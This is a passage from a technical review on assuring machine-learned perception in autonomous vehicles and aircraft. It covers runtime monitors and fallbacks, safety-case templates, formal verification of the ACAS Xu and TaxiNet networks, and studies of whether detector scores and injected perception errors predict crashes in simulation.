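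He and Schumann's own example is a drone that uses a network to taxi along the centre line of a runway. Its architecture follows the ASTM standard F3269, under which engineers treat the network's output as untrusted even when its inputs are sound. A conventional monitor, certified separately, checks the network's behaviour during operation. If the network can't be trusted, a switch hands control to a simpler fallback that operates with some restrictions. He and Schumann add a second network, so the monitor can try the other network first and use the fallback only if neither is good enough. The switch also needs rules that stop it from jumping back and forth.

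In 2023, Simon Diemert and colleagues proposed a grade specifically for AI. It combines a component's existing integrity level with a rating of how complex its task is, based on how varied the inputs are and how open the correct output is to interpretation. The combined level determines which development and test methods the team should use. A network that reads one dial would therefore need less rigour than one that interprets a busy street, even if an error were equally dangerous in both. A redundant channel could still earn credit by lowering the integrity level that goes into the calculation. The scheme is a research proposal and isn't part of the standards discussed here.

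### A safety case for the pair

The standards leave engineers to argue in their own words that a monitor and a component are safe together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), from the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for the UK's defence science laboratory that show what such an argument could look like.

The top claim of the monitor template concerns the whole subsystem, and three claims support it. The learned sensor has the required property, the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and the recovery action brings it back in time. A further claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues regard as the important one, has to justify that these three together produce the safe behaviour at the top. The template uses three types of guard:

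- An environment guard watches for conditions in which the component performs badly. It can be as simple as a light sensor that stops a drone from flying in the dark.
- A health guard looks for signs of stress inside the component. For example, it can change the most influential parts of an image slightly and check whether the network still gives the same answer.
- A behaviour guard checks whether the outputs stay within set limits.

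Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery action because the argument requires more confidence in these than in the sensor. This would exclude the monitor car's small fog network. They also list "defeaters" for each part of the argument, which are reasons a claim might be wrong. One is that the sensor and its guard may depend on the same GPS signal or perform poorly in the same situations. Engineers can give the guard a different type of input or a separate computer, or they can accept some dependence and include it in their estimate of confidence. Another defeater is that the monitor may become outdated, since retraining the component can change which failures the monitor catches.

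Some of their example claims depend heavily on failures being independent. If two cameras each find 85% of vehicles, the template's claim is that both miss a vehicle only 2% of the time, supported by test results showing that the failures are independent. They warn in a footnote that the figure depends on weather and time of day, and advise using the worst case. In another example, five independent sensors that each find 90% of objects find 99.1% by majority vote. But if all five miss the same 5% of objects because the training data contained nothing like them, the majority finds only about 95%, even though each sensor still finds 90%. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this kind of gap in the training data more serious than rain, which they expect to cause inconsistent errors that the system can notice.

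### Does a simple checker lower the demands on the component?

A checker is useful because checking a plan can be much easier than making one. Planning a path through traffic is complicated, but software can test whether a proposed path crosses the position of a known object with a short calculation that engineers can verify in full. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which formalizes this argument, the main channel needs only a measured failure rate, while the demanding claim of perfection applies to the checker, a small program.

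For perception, no such shortcut is obvious. To check whether the detector has missed a stop sign, a monitor has to know that the sign is there, which is the task the detector was built for. A path check needs the same information. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask whether engineers can describe a region that is both safe and useful in terms that are easier to assure than the network itself. They doubt this works for the direct outputs of a learned component, because a small change in the image can produce a large error that still lies within the permitted limits.

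Even where a monitor is feasible, engineers still have to show that it checks the right property, that its sensors don't fail along with the component's, and that the vehicle can recover in time. Adding a monitor may still be worthwhile, since they can use conventional methods for much of this work, but only if they actually do it. None of these schemes gives credit for an unverified monitor alongside an unverified network.

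The component also has to be fairly good even if the monitor is flawless, because the fallback is itself risky. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous failure and stops the car, and one stop in 10,000 leads to a serious crash because another car hits it from behind. If the detector fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours, the stops cause one serious crash every ten million hours. If it fails once an hour, they cause one every 10,000 hours.

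## Formal verification of a learned component inside its control loop

Engineers base the credit they give a monitor or a second channel on estimated failure rates. Formal verification instead aims to prove mathematically that a model has some property in every case the model allows. For learned components, researchers have attempted such proofs both for the network alone and for the vehicle it controls.

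An open-loop proof shows that the output of a single network run meets a condition for every input in some range. For instance, it might show that a collision-avoidance network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead. A closed-loop proof covers the vehicle's behavior over time, so it has to combine the network with a model of how the vehicle moves. Even if the network meets the open-loop condition, the aircraft could still collide because it turned too late or turned back too soon.

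### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to advise its own aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. An early prototype replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

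*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of such networks. Each network has 300 units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Checking every combination of these two cases could mean solving 2³⁰⁰ problems. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some units' outputs to break this rule and repairing them as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. If the search shows that no violating input exists, the property holds for the whole input range.

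Katz and colleagues tried ten properties:

- Two properties say that the network never advises carrying on in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested.
- One says that the score for carrying on stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. It held on 41 networks, and the search ran out of time on four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total.
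- One says that carrying on never comes out as the worst option in similar conditions. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.
- Six properties each concern a single network. Four held, one ran out of time and one failed, on an input where the network departed from the original table.

None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work.

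### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up the question for the 45 networks. They started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small cells. A near-collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. The first attempt used about 1.27 million cells, which differed in the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and in the previous advice.
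2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if they had followed a particular piece of advice.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep only the points where it really gives that advice.
4. Repeat. If no earlier states remain, that near-collision can't happen. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, which is outside the system's range, the steps form a path from a normal start to a near-collision.

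Because of the rounding, the network receives only a finite number of inputs, so the researchers could run it on all of them instead of reasoning about its layers. But the result then applies to the rounded system, so they replayed each dangerous path on the original networks.

The search found near-collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range, and the intruder still hit it. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system told it to turn back into it, causing a near-collision that wouldn't have happened without the system. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce near-collisions across many simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some near-collisions itself.

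Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. With the altitudes converging, near-collisions occurred about once in 21 million encounters. In the same-altitude near-collisions, the aircraft with the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

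They also proved safety, but only for the rounded system and only when its aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The original networks allowed a near-collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

These results assume that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The dangerous paths are more convincing as a result, because a system that fails under ideal conditions can't rely on better ones in service. However, the safety proof is weaker, since a real intruder may turn. The proof also checks for near-collisions only once a second, and in that time two fast aircraft can close by up to 2,400 feet, more than twice the width of the danger zone. Bak and Tran say the method could extend to continuous time.

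### Replacing a camera and a network with a table

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, whereas a camera image contains hundreds of thousands. Nobody can write an equation for how a wet taxiway at dusk produces those numbers. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems for TaxiNet, a vision network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, with average errors of about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

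The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true state. They divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions. For heading, their counts give these shares:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
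|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, within about 11.7° | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading and does the same for distance, and the controller steers using those estimates. The aircraft then moves to a new band. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course. For 30 steps this takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

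Unlike the matrix alone, the calculation accounts for how an error's effect depends on the aircraft's position. A wrong heading near the centre line may do no harm, because the controller can correct it after the next image, but the same error near the edge may take the aircraft off the taxiway.

### What the guard gained and what it cost

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime guard, a set of rules that detect values of TaxiNet's internal units associated with large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of discarded images in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The researchers built a new confusion matrix from only the images that passed, so the guard's estimated benefit is based on TaxiNet's own errors and not on an assumed detection rate.

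The guard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. The published results are curves without a table of values, but a hand calculation from the published model code gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway over four steps without the guard and 0.4% with it. The researchers used short sequences because a separate planner gives the aircraft a new waypoint every few steps.

The rules discarded 1,983 images, or 17.9% of the total. If every new image had the same independent chance of failing, a system that hands over after three failures in a row would do so at about one step in 170, and after five at about one in 5,400. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the probability of aborting as very small. But successive images look alike, as in Pai's taxiing example. If skid marks on one stretch of taxiway triggered the rules every time, the system would hand over far more often than the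 model predicts. In the model, the aircraft also stays where it is while the system retakes the picture, so the delay has no effect.

The researchers also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images. These calculations were much slower and didn't get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out any error that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700.

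### Daylight and darkness

The probabilities from the TaxiNet model hold only if the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see, and if the mix of images it sees never changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and describe their result as an average case. Watson, Alur and colleagues tested what happens when the mix changes in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). They sorted the same kind of TaxiNet data into bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

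They then modelled 40 steps in different light. The aircraft had at least a 90% probability of starting on the centre line and heading straight, and the figures assume the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of straying too far from the line |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
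| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the older method, which uses one confusion matrix for all the images and so treats day and night as alternating at random from one step to the next. If half of all real runs were bright and half dark, the average would be about 29%, so the older method is roughly right on average. But it is ten times too pessimistic by day and far too optimistic by night, so it would give a safety engineer no reason to limit the ODD to daylight.

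Separate matrices for bright and dark conditions account only for the dependence that the researchers anticipated. In each model, errors are still independent from step to step for a given position, so neither matrix represents the run of similar errors that a worn centre line would cause.

Perception errors may also coincide with problems elsewhere in the vehicle. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that an overall perception error rate is enough for a system guarantee if perception failures are unrelated to failures of other components. Heavy rain could break this condition by both blurring the image and making the wheels slip.

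### Errors that matter to the planner

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) apply the same approach to cars in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They use a detector's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that a car meets a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "the car never enters the crossing while a pedestrian is on it". In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian on the pavement, and they vary the car's parameters and the detector's precision and recall.

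A car's speed affects how many looks its detector gets at a pedestrian while there is still time to stop. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian 5% of the time, independently at each look. A slow car that can still stop after any of four looks fails to stop about once in 160,000 approaches. A faster car with the same detector, and so the same confusion matrix, has time for only two looks and fails once in 400.

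A later refinement, the proposition-labelled confusion matrix, replaces object classes with the statements that the planner acts on. If three pedestrians stand at a crossing and the detector finds one, an ordinary count records two misses. The new matrix records a correct answer if the planner's decision depends only on whether anyone is there. Likewise, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian counts as an error only if the car treats them differently. Engineers therefore have to make a new matrix if the planner changes.

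### Guarantees for the worst case

An average-case result doesn't rule out failure on a particular run. Păsăreanu's talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes an analysis of TaxiNet that drops the probabilities. It allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and works out which ones would still keep the aircraft on the taxiway. Many wrong estimates are harmless. For example, when the aircraft is well to one side and pointing away from the line, the network can report that it is central or that it is heading straight, as long as it doesn't report both.

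A runtime monitor can't check this rule directly because it has no access to the aircraft's true position. The analysis therefore also produces a rule about the sequence of estimates alone, and the monitor switches to a safe state when the estimates violate it. This protects the aircraft in any light if the model of its movement is right. In effect, the monitor infers the position from past commands to the aircraft, so a slipping wheel could make the inferred position wrong. The monitor may also stop the aircraft often if the network is poor. Păsăreanu examined this by comparing a more accurate network with a less accurate one.

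### What has scaled by 2026

Methods that use only a confusion matrix can handle a network of any size, since the matrix's size depends only on the number of output bands. Watson and colleagues also made long journeys faster to analyse by calculating a summary of each type of segment once and then chaining the summaries together. Calculating the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet, while the standard model checker needed 482 seconds for 64 bright segments in a row.

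They also have a rule for journeys whose segments come in an order not known in advance. If every type of segment fails with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the vehicle in an acceptable starting position for the next one, then a journey of k segments in any order fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1%, the upper bound for 50 segments is about 39%. The true probability may be much lower, because the rule assumes the worst permitted starting position for every segment.

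Watson and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated model racing car with a lidar network. In the worst case, the car failed on 6.9% of runs with four right turns and on 33.8% with four left turns. They suggest that a designer might accept the car on a clockwise track but not on an anticlockwise one. The model gives the car perfect knowledge of which kind of segment it is on.

Proofs that cover every image in a set are harder to scale. Watson and colleagues write that methods for analysing a network's internal calculations generally work only for networks of modest size. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this kind of proof with a learned stand-in for the camera, which produces observations from the vehicle's state and some extra numbers that represent variation in the scene. The method divides the possible starting states into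 cells and searches each for a failure by simulation. It also calculates limits on every observation, control action and next state that could follow, working both forwards and backwards. The proof covers only what the stand-in can produce, so it would miss low sun reflected off a wet surface, for example, if the stand-in never learned to produce it.

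## Tests of whether component scores predict driving outcomes

The derivations and proofs described so far are ways to calculate how a component's errors would affect a vehicle. Researchers can also measure the effect by scoring a component on its own, then putting it into a simulated car and counting the crashes. The results depend on the component. One experiment found that cars with higher-scoring object detectors had fewer collisions. For networks that steer a car or plan its path, several studies found that scores were poor predictors of how well the car drove.

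### Steering and planning

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the earlier studies. Codevilla and colleagues (2018) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Dauner and colleagues (2023) used another simulator, nuPlan. Both groups found little or no correlation between a model's prediction accuracy on recorded data and how well it drove in simulation.

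Haq and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of a network that uses camera images to keep a car in its lane. They concluded that engineers can't use open-loop tests to judge whether steering predictions are safe. Stocco and colleagues later repeated the study with better methods and found a closer relation between the two kinds of test, so part of the mismatch came from the first study's methods.

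Two networks can get the same score in an open-loop test and still drive differently. Suppose both turn the front wheels one degree wrong in every frame, but the first errs to the left and right alternately while the second always errs to the left. At 36 km/h, the first car stays close to the middle of its lane. The second drifts about 0.3 metres in one second and 1.3 metres in two unless it corrects itself. In an open-loop test, every recorded image shows the road from where the human driver was, so the drift never builds up and the scores are the same. In a closed-loop test, the second network soon has to steer from the edge of the lane, a position that may be rare in its training data.

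Scores for planners have a similar problem because they usually measure the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. A planner that passes a parked van scores badly if the human waited behind it, even if both choices were safe. It scores well if it copies the human's path but stops a metre later and hits the car ahead.

This matters most for end-to-end cars. Their obvious component score is the accuracy of their steering or path predictions, and that kind of score has the weakest record of predicting how a car drives.

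### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier and colleagues ran the most direct test for detectors. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors. They ran each detector in the same simulated car, with the same tracker, planner and controller. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km each, through dense traffic in six towns.

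For each detector, the researchers counted collisions and calculated CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They correlated these results with five component scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the component score and the driving result rise and fall together in a straight line.

| Component score | What it measures | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
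|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | Average precision, plus errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | Objects found and false detections | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average orientation similarity | Average precision, adjusted for errors in heading | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement error | Mean distance between the path planned from the detections and the path planned from the true objects | 0.770 | 0.784 |
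| Final displacement error | The same distance at the end of the path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

All five scores predicted the driving results fairly well. The two that use the planner's output predicted collisions less well than the three that use only the detections, even though the planner's output affects braking more directly. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of their route.

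Calculating the component scores also took only about four minutes, while driving all the routes with one detector took three days on one graphics card. A team choosing among dozens of candidate detectors could reasonably use average precision to discard the worst ones.

The experiment is probably close to the best case for component scores, though. Schreier and colleagues point out that they used only one planner, and that another might depend on different details of the detections. The simulator also gave the car the location of its lane and the colour of the traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users, and missed lights or misread lane markings could not cause a crash.

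Two features of the design may also have raised the correlations. The researchers calculated each component score from the same drives in which they counted collisions, so the score covered exactly the situations the car met. Engineers normally score a detector on recordings from another vehicle, which may contain different situations. Including half-trained detectors probably also widened the range of quality. Good detectors have scores that are closer together, and a small difference in score is less likely to predict which one leads to fewer collisions.

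Sixteen detectors are also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the nuScenes score's correlation of 0.907 runs from about 0.75 to 0.97. The experiment therefore can't show that this score predicts collisions better than average precision, which has a correlation of 0.903.

### Scores based on a planner

The idea of judging a detector by its effect on the planner is older than this experiment. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, argued that a detector's mistakes should count according to how much they change what the car does. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), takes four steps:

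1. Train a network on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, given the map and the objects around it. The network gives a probability for each square of a grid with 0.3-metre cells.
2. Run the network with the true objects in a scene.
3. Run it again with the objects that the detector reported.
4. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ at each future moment, and add up the differences.

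The difference at one moment is

sum over all squares of P × log(P / Q)

where P is a square's probability given the true objects and Q is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the grid has only two squares, one for stopping behind a stationary car and one for driving on. Given the true objects, the network assigns stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the stationary car, the network assigns stopping only 10%, and the difference is about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car parked in a side street, the probabilities don't change, so the difference is zero. Average precision would treat the two misses alike.

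Philion and colleagues asked people to judge scenes in which PKL and standard scores disagreed. People agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This suggests that PKL matches human intuition about which mistakes are serious, but it doesn't show that cars with a better PKL crash less. The method also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the few seconds it covers, so it misses much of what a closed-loop test would measure.

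Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a large change of plan doesn't necessarily do much harm. A car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there changes its plan a lot but loses only a few seconds. If the car misjudges a real cone's position and moves over only slightly, its plan barely changes, but it hits the cone.

Their alternative applies to planners that give each possible action a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be, and choose the action with the highest expected value. They split each perception error into a part that changes the comparison between actions, which they call planning-critical, and a part that doesn't. In their example, a car 2 metres wide drives along a road 6 metres wide with a cone on it:

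- Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within a metre of the car's centre line, and 0 otherwise.
- Braking hard to a stop has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is.

The cone is 2 to 3 metres to one side, so the car should drive on. The perception system places it 0 to 1 metre to that side, which lowers the expected utility of driving on from 0 to −10 and makes the car brake unnecessarily. By Li and Yang's measure, a third of this error is planning-critical. If the system had placed the cone 2 to 3 metres to the other side, the position error would have been 5 metres instead of 2, but the car would have correctly driven on. A score that measures only position error would wrongly rate the second mistake as worse.

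Both scores depend on a particular planner, so changing the planner could change how the same detectors rank. Li and Yang's method also needs a planner with an explicit utility function, which many learned planners don't have.

### Scores based on distance, speed and braking

Other researchers leave out the planner and calculate from positions and speeds how dangerous each mistake is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the car and each object will be during the time the car needs to brake. An undetected object counts as safety-critical if it would come closer than a safe distance. The score then falls according to the likely impact speed and whether the other road user has a crumple zone. If a collision would probably kill someone, the metric sets that frame's score to 0.

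Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, score object detection and lane detection together because a mistake in one can make a mistake in the other dangerous. An undetected car in the next lane may do no harm if the automated car locates its own lane correctly. But if the automated car also places its lane boundary too far over, so that the undetected car is inside the supposed lane, the two may collide. Separate tests of the two detectors would record the same errors whether they happened together or on different days.

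Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, translate each mistake into the braking or steering it could require. For a stationary object, the necessary braking is

speed² / (2 × (distance − speed × reaction time))

The researchers assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car that first detects a stationary vehicle at 30 metres then has to brake at about 3.7 m/s², and one that first detects it at 20 metres has to brake at about 6.1 m/s². The researchers count 4 m/s² or more as critical and more than 6 m/s² as an emergency.

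For objects that don't exist, the measure is the average braking multiplied by the time the false detection lasts. In one recording, a falsely detected vehicle about 20 metres ahead persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h. A count of false detections can mislead because it ignores how long they last. On the nuScenes recordings, one detection system reported about 36,000 cars that didn't exist and another about 40,000, but the first system's false detections lasted longer and would have caused 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

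Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two public driving datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the study's criticality thresholds. Most errors that lower a detector's score would therefore have had little effect on the car.

The remaining errors aren't all dangerous either. To decide whether a collision was possible, the researchers assumed that every vehicle might brake, accelerate or swerve within certain limits, and ignored lanes and road edges. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical for braking in the nuScenes data weren't in the recording car's path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to the side. When the researchers instead predicted a single path for each vehicle, the number of critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47. The share of errors that counts as critical depends heavily on the definition of a possible collision. Kaul and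 colleagues recommend their scores for finding recordings worth examining, not for certifying safety.

### Why the safety scores disagree

Two safety scores can rank the same detectors in opposite orders because they weigh mistakes differently. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which weights each object by its distance from the car, whether their paths cross, and the time until they would collide. The study combined the model's weighted precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

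On 894 nuScenes scenes, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.21 and a rank correlation of 0.32. The correlations were highest, close to 0.6, in scenes with at most four cars where the researchers had deleted some correct detections.

In one scene that shows how the disagreement arises, the car is turning right at a junction while two other cars cross in front of it. The researchers ran two detectors, PointPillars and SSN, and then altered the detections by adding a phantom car or deleting the nearest real one.

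| Scene | PKL, PointPillars | PKL, SSN | Criticality score, PointPillars | Criticality score, SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detections | 0.68 | 3.67 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| One phantom car added | 20.74 | 5.17 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Nearest real car deleted | 4.50 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

In the original scene, PointPillars reported two phantom cars almost directly in front of the vehicle. The criticality score penalized them because they were so close. PKL didn't, presumably because they hardly changed the predicted path. Adding a third phantom made PointPillars' PKL about 30 times worse and reversed the detectors' ranking.

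The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants to use PKL in a safety case. When the researchers deleted the nearest real car from SSN's detections, SSN's PKL improved slightly. A team could explain this by looking at the planned paths, but judged by the score alone, missing the car would look like an improvement.

Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both scores indicate something about safety and that engineers should use them together. But neither their study nor the user survey by Philion and colleagues measured collisions. Schreier and colleagues did measure them, and found that ordinary average precision predicted collisions better than either of their planner-based scores. Those scores were displacement errors rather than PKL, so PKL might do better in the same experiment.

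### Injecting errors between perception and control

Engineers can also add chosen errors to the information a car's perception system passes on and observe which ones cause crashes. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using 18,356 simulated runs, about half of them with added errors. In each run, the car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. Without added errors, it crashed in roughly 1% of runs.

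| Added error | Odds of a crash, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| A real car goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| A whole sector of the view is blind | 4.9 times |
| All positions are rotated, as with a misaligned camera | 2.5 times |
| A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| The information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Distances to the junction are wrong | 1.5 times, which could be chance |

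The danger of an error depended on the situation, which the averages don't show. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line of traffic raised the odds of a crash about sixfold, but doing the same with the third car lowered them to about a quarter. A detector's recall would be the same whichever of the five cars it missed. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while rotating it to the left had no detectable effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the junction, where all the traffic comes from the left.

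A 0.29-second delay didn't measurably raise the odds of a crash, but a 0.58-second delay tripled them. A test on recorded frames that ignores processing time would give the same score whether a detector produces its output immediately or half a second later.

The researchers also compared intermittent errors with permanent ones. At a setting of 10%, an intermittent error appeared at random in 10% of the processing cycles of every run, while a permanent error lasted for the whole run but occurred in only 10% of runs. Both affect the same share of cycles on average, so a score pooled over all the runs wouldn't distinguish them. Across all settings, intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a crash by 2.3 and permanent errors by 3.9. This is experimental evidence for the problem with the two stop-sign detectors that each miss 5% of frames.

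The average closest distance between the car and other traffic fell from 8.6 metres to 7.0 metres in the runs with added errors. The fall was about as large at a setting of 1% as at 25%, even though almost none of the runs meant for permanent errors at 1% contained an error. Something else about these runs probably brought the cars closer together. The crash figures look more reliable, since the odds of a crash didn't measurably rise at 1% or 5% and were 8.5 times higher at 50%.

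A component's hazard boundary separates the errors a vehicle can tolerate from those that lead to a hazard. In this experiment, the boundary for delay probably lies between 0.29 and 0.58 seconds. That range applies only to this car, with its simple controller, at this junction. Finding the whole boundary would mean searching combinations of errors and traffic situations, and there are far too many to simulate them all. Nascimento and colleagues tried 200 combinations of error settings in a single traffic situation.

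A detector team can use even a partial boundary to decide what to test. For example, the boundary could supply some of the dangerous error sequences used in the ISCaP calculation, and the team could then measure how often its detector produces them.

### Testing the whole car

A tester can also ignore the components and judge only what the car does. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part assessment of this kind, designed at the University of Michigan. The tester needs no knowledge of the car's software, so the method works equally well for modular and end-to-end cars.

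The first part resembles a human driving test. The car has to handle known situations, such as following another vehicle or reacting when one cuts in, at several levels of risk. It passes a trial if it doesn't crash.

The second part estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic based on recordings of real driving. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful miles. Liu and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the crash rate for the change.

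Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles and the car crashes in one of every ten, so it has one such crash per million miles. A simulator could make cut-ins 1,000 times as frequent and count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. In 100,000 simulated miles, the car would then meet about 1,000 cut-ins and crash about 100 times. Those crashes count as 0.1 crashes per 100,000 miles, which is the correct rate of one per million. The same distance in ordinary traffic would include about one cut-in and probably no crash.

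Part II of the study applied the assessment to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competency tests and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 34 times the limit of 89 crashes per million miles in the sample safety case discussed earlier. The assessment also found previously unknown unsafe situations.

The assessment covers some behaviour that a detector test does not measure. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that stays in another vehicle's blind spot. The car's detector may report the other vehicle correctly in every frame, but the car's position makes a cut-in more likely.

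The assessment doesn't by itself show which component caused a crash, so engineers still need component tests to find what to repair. Its crash rate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic. Making events 1,000 times as frequent doesn't help with those the simulator never produces, which might include a truck carrying an upright stop sign.

### Ranking detectors and limiting rare crashes

A component score that correlates strongly with collisions is useful for ranking detectors, but it doesn't give a crash rate. A score could rank 16 detectors in exactly the right order even if the cars using them all crashed far too often. Schreier and colleagues' detectors covered about 54 km each. If a car drove that far without a collision, an engineer could be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once every 18 km on average.

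To support the limit of 89 crashes per million miles with the same confidence, the car would have to drive about 54,000 km without a crash, or 1,000 times as far. At three days per 54 km, one graphics card would need about eight years to simulate that distance. Importance sampling can shorten this time considerably, but only for dangers that the simulator can produce.

An engineer also cannot extend the trend between score and collisions to a very good detector. The trend comes from detectors whose cars crash often, probably because the detectors miss ordinary cars in ordinary traffic. A car whose detector no longer makes those mistakes would crash mainly for other reasons, such as an unusual vehicle that the detector never recognizes, a late detection at a busy junction, or a position that the car has steered itself into. The score is an average over recorded frames, which include few unusual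 vehicles and none of the positions that the car's own steering would produce, so two detectors with nearly identical scores could have crash rates that differ several-fold.

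## Experiments with monitors and fallbacks

The credit formula multiplies a component's rate of dangerous failures by the share that its safeguard doesn't avert. Engineers can measure the safeguard's coverage once and reuse the figure after retraining the component only if retraining doesn't change the coverage. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether it does by pairing one monitor with five versions of the same learned driver in simulation. The monitor's coverage fell as the driver improved, and in some conditions the car crashed more often with the best driver than with an earlier, worse one.

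### One monitor and five versions of a driver

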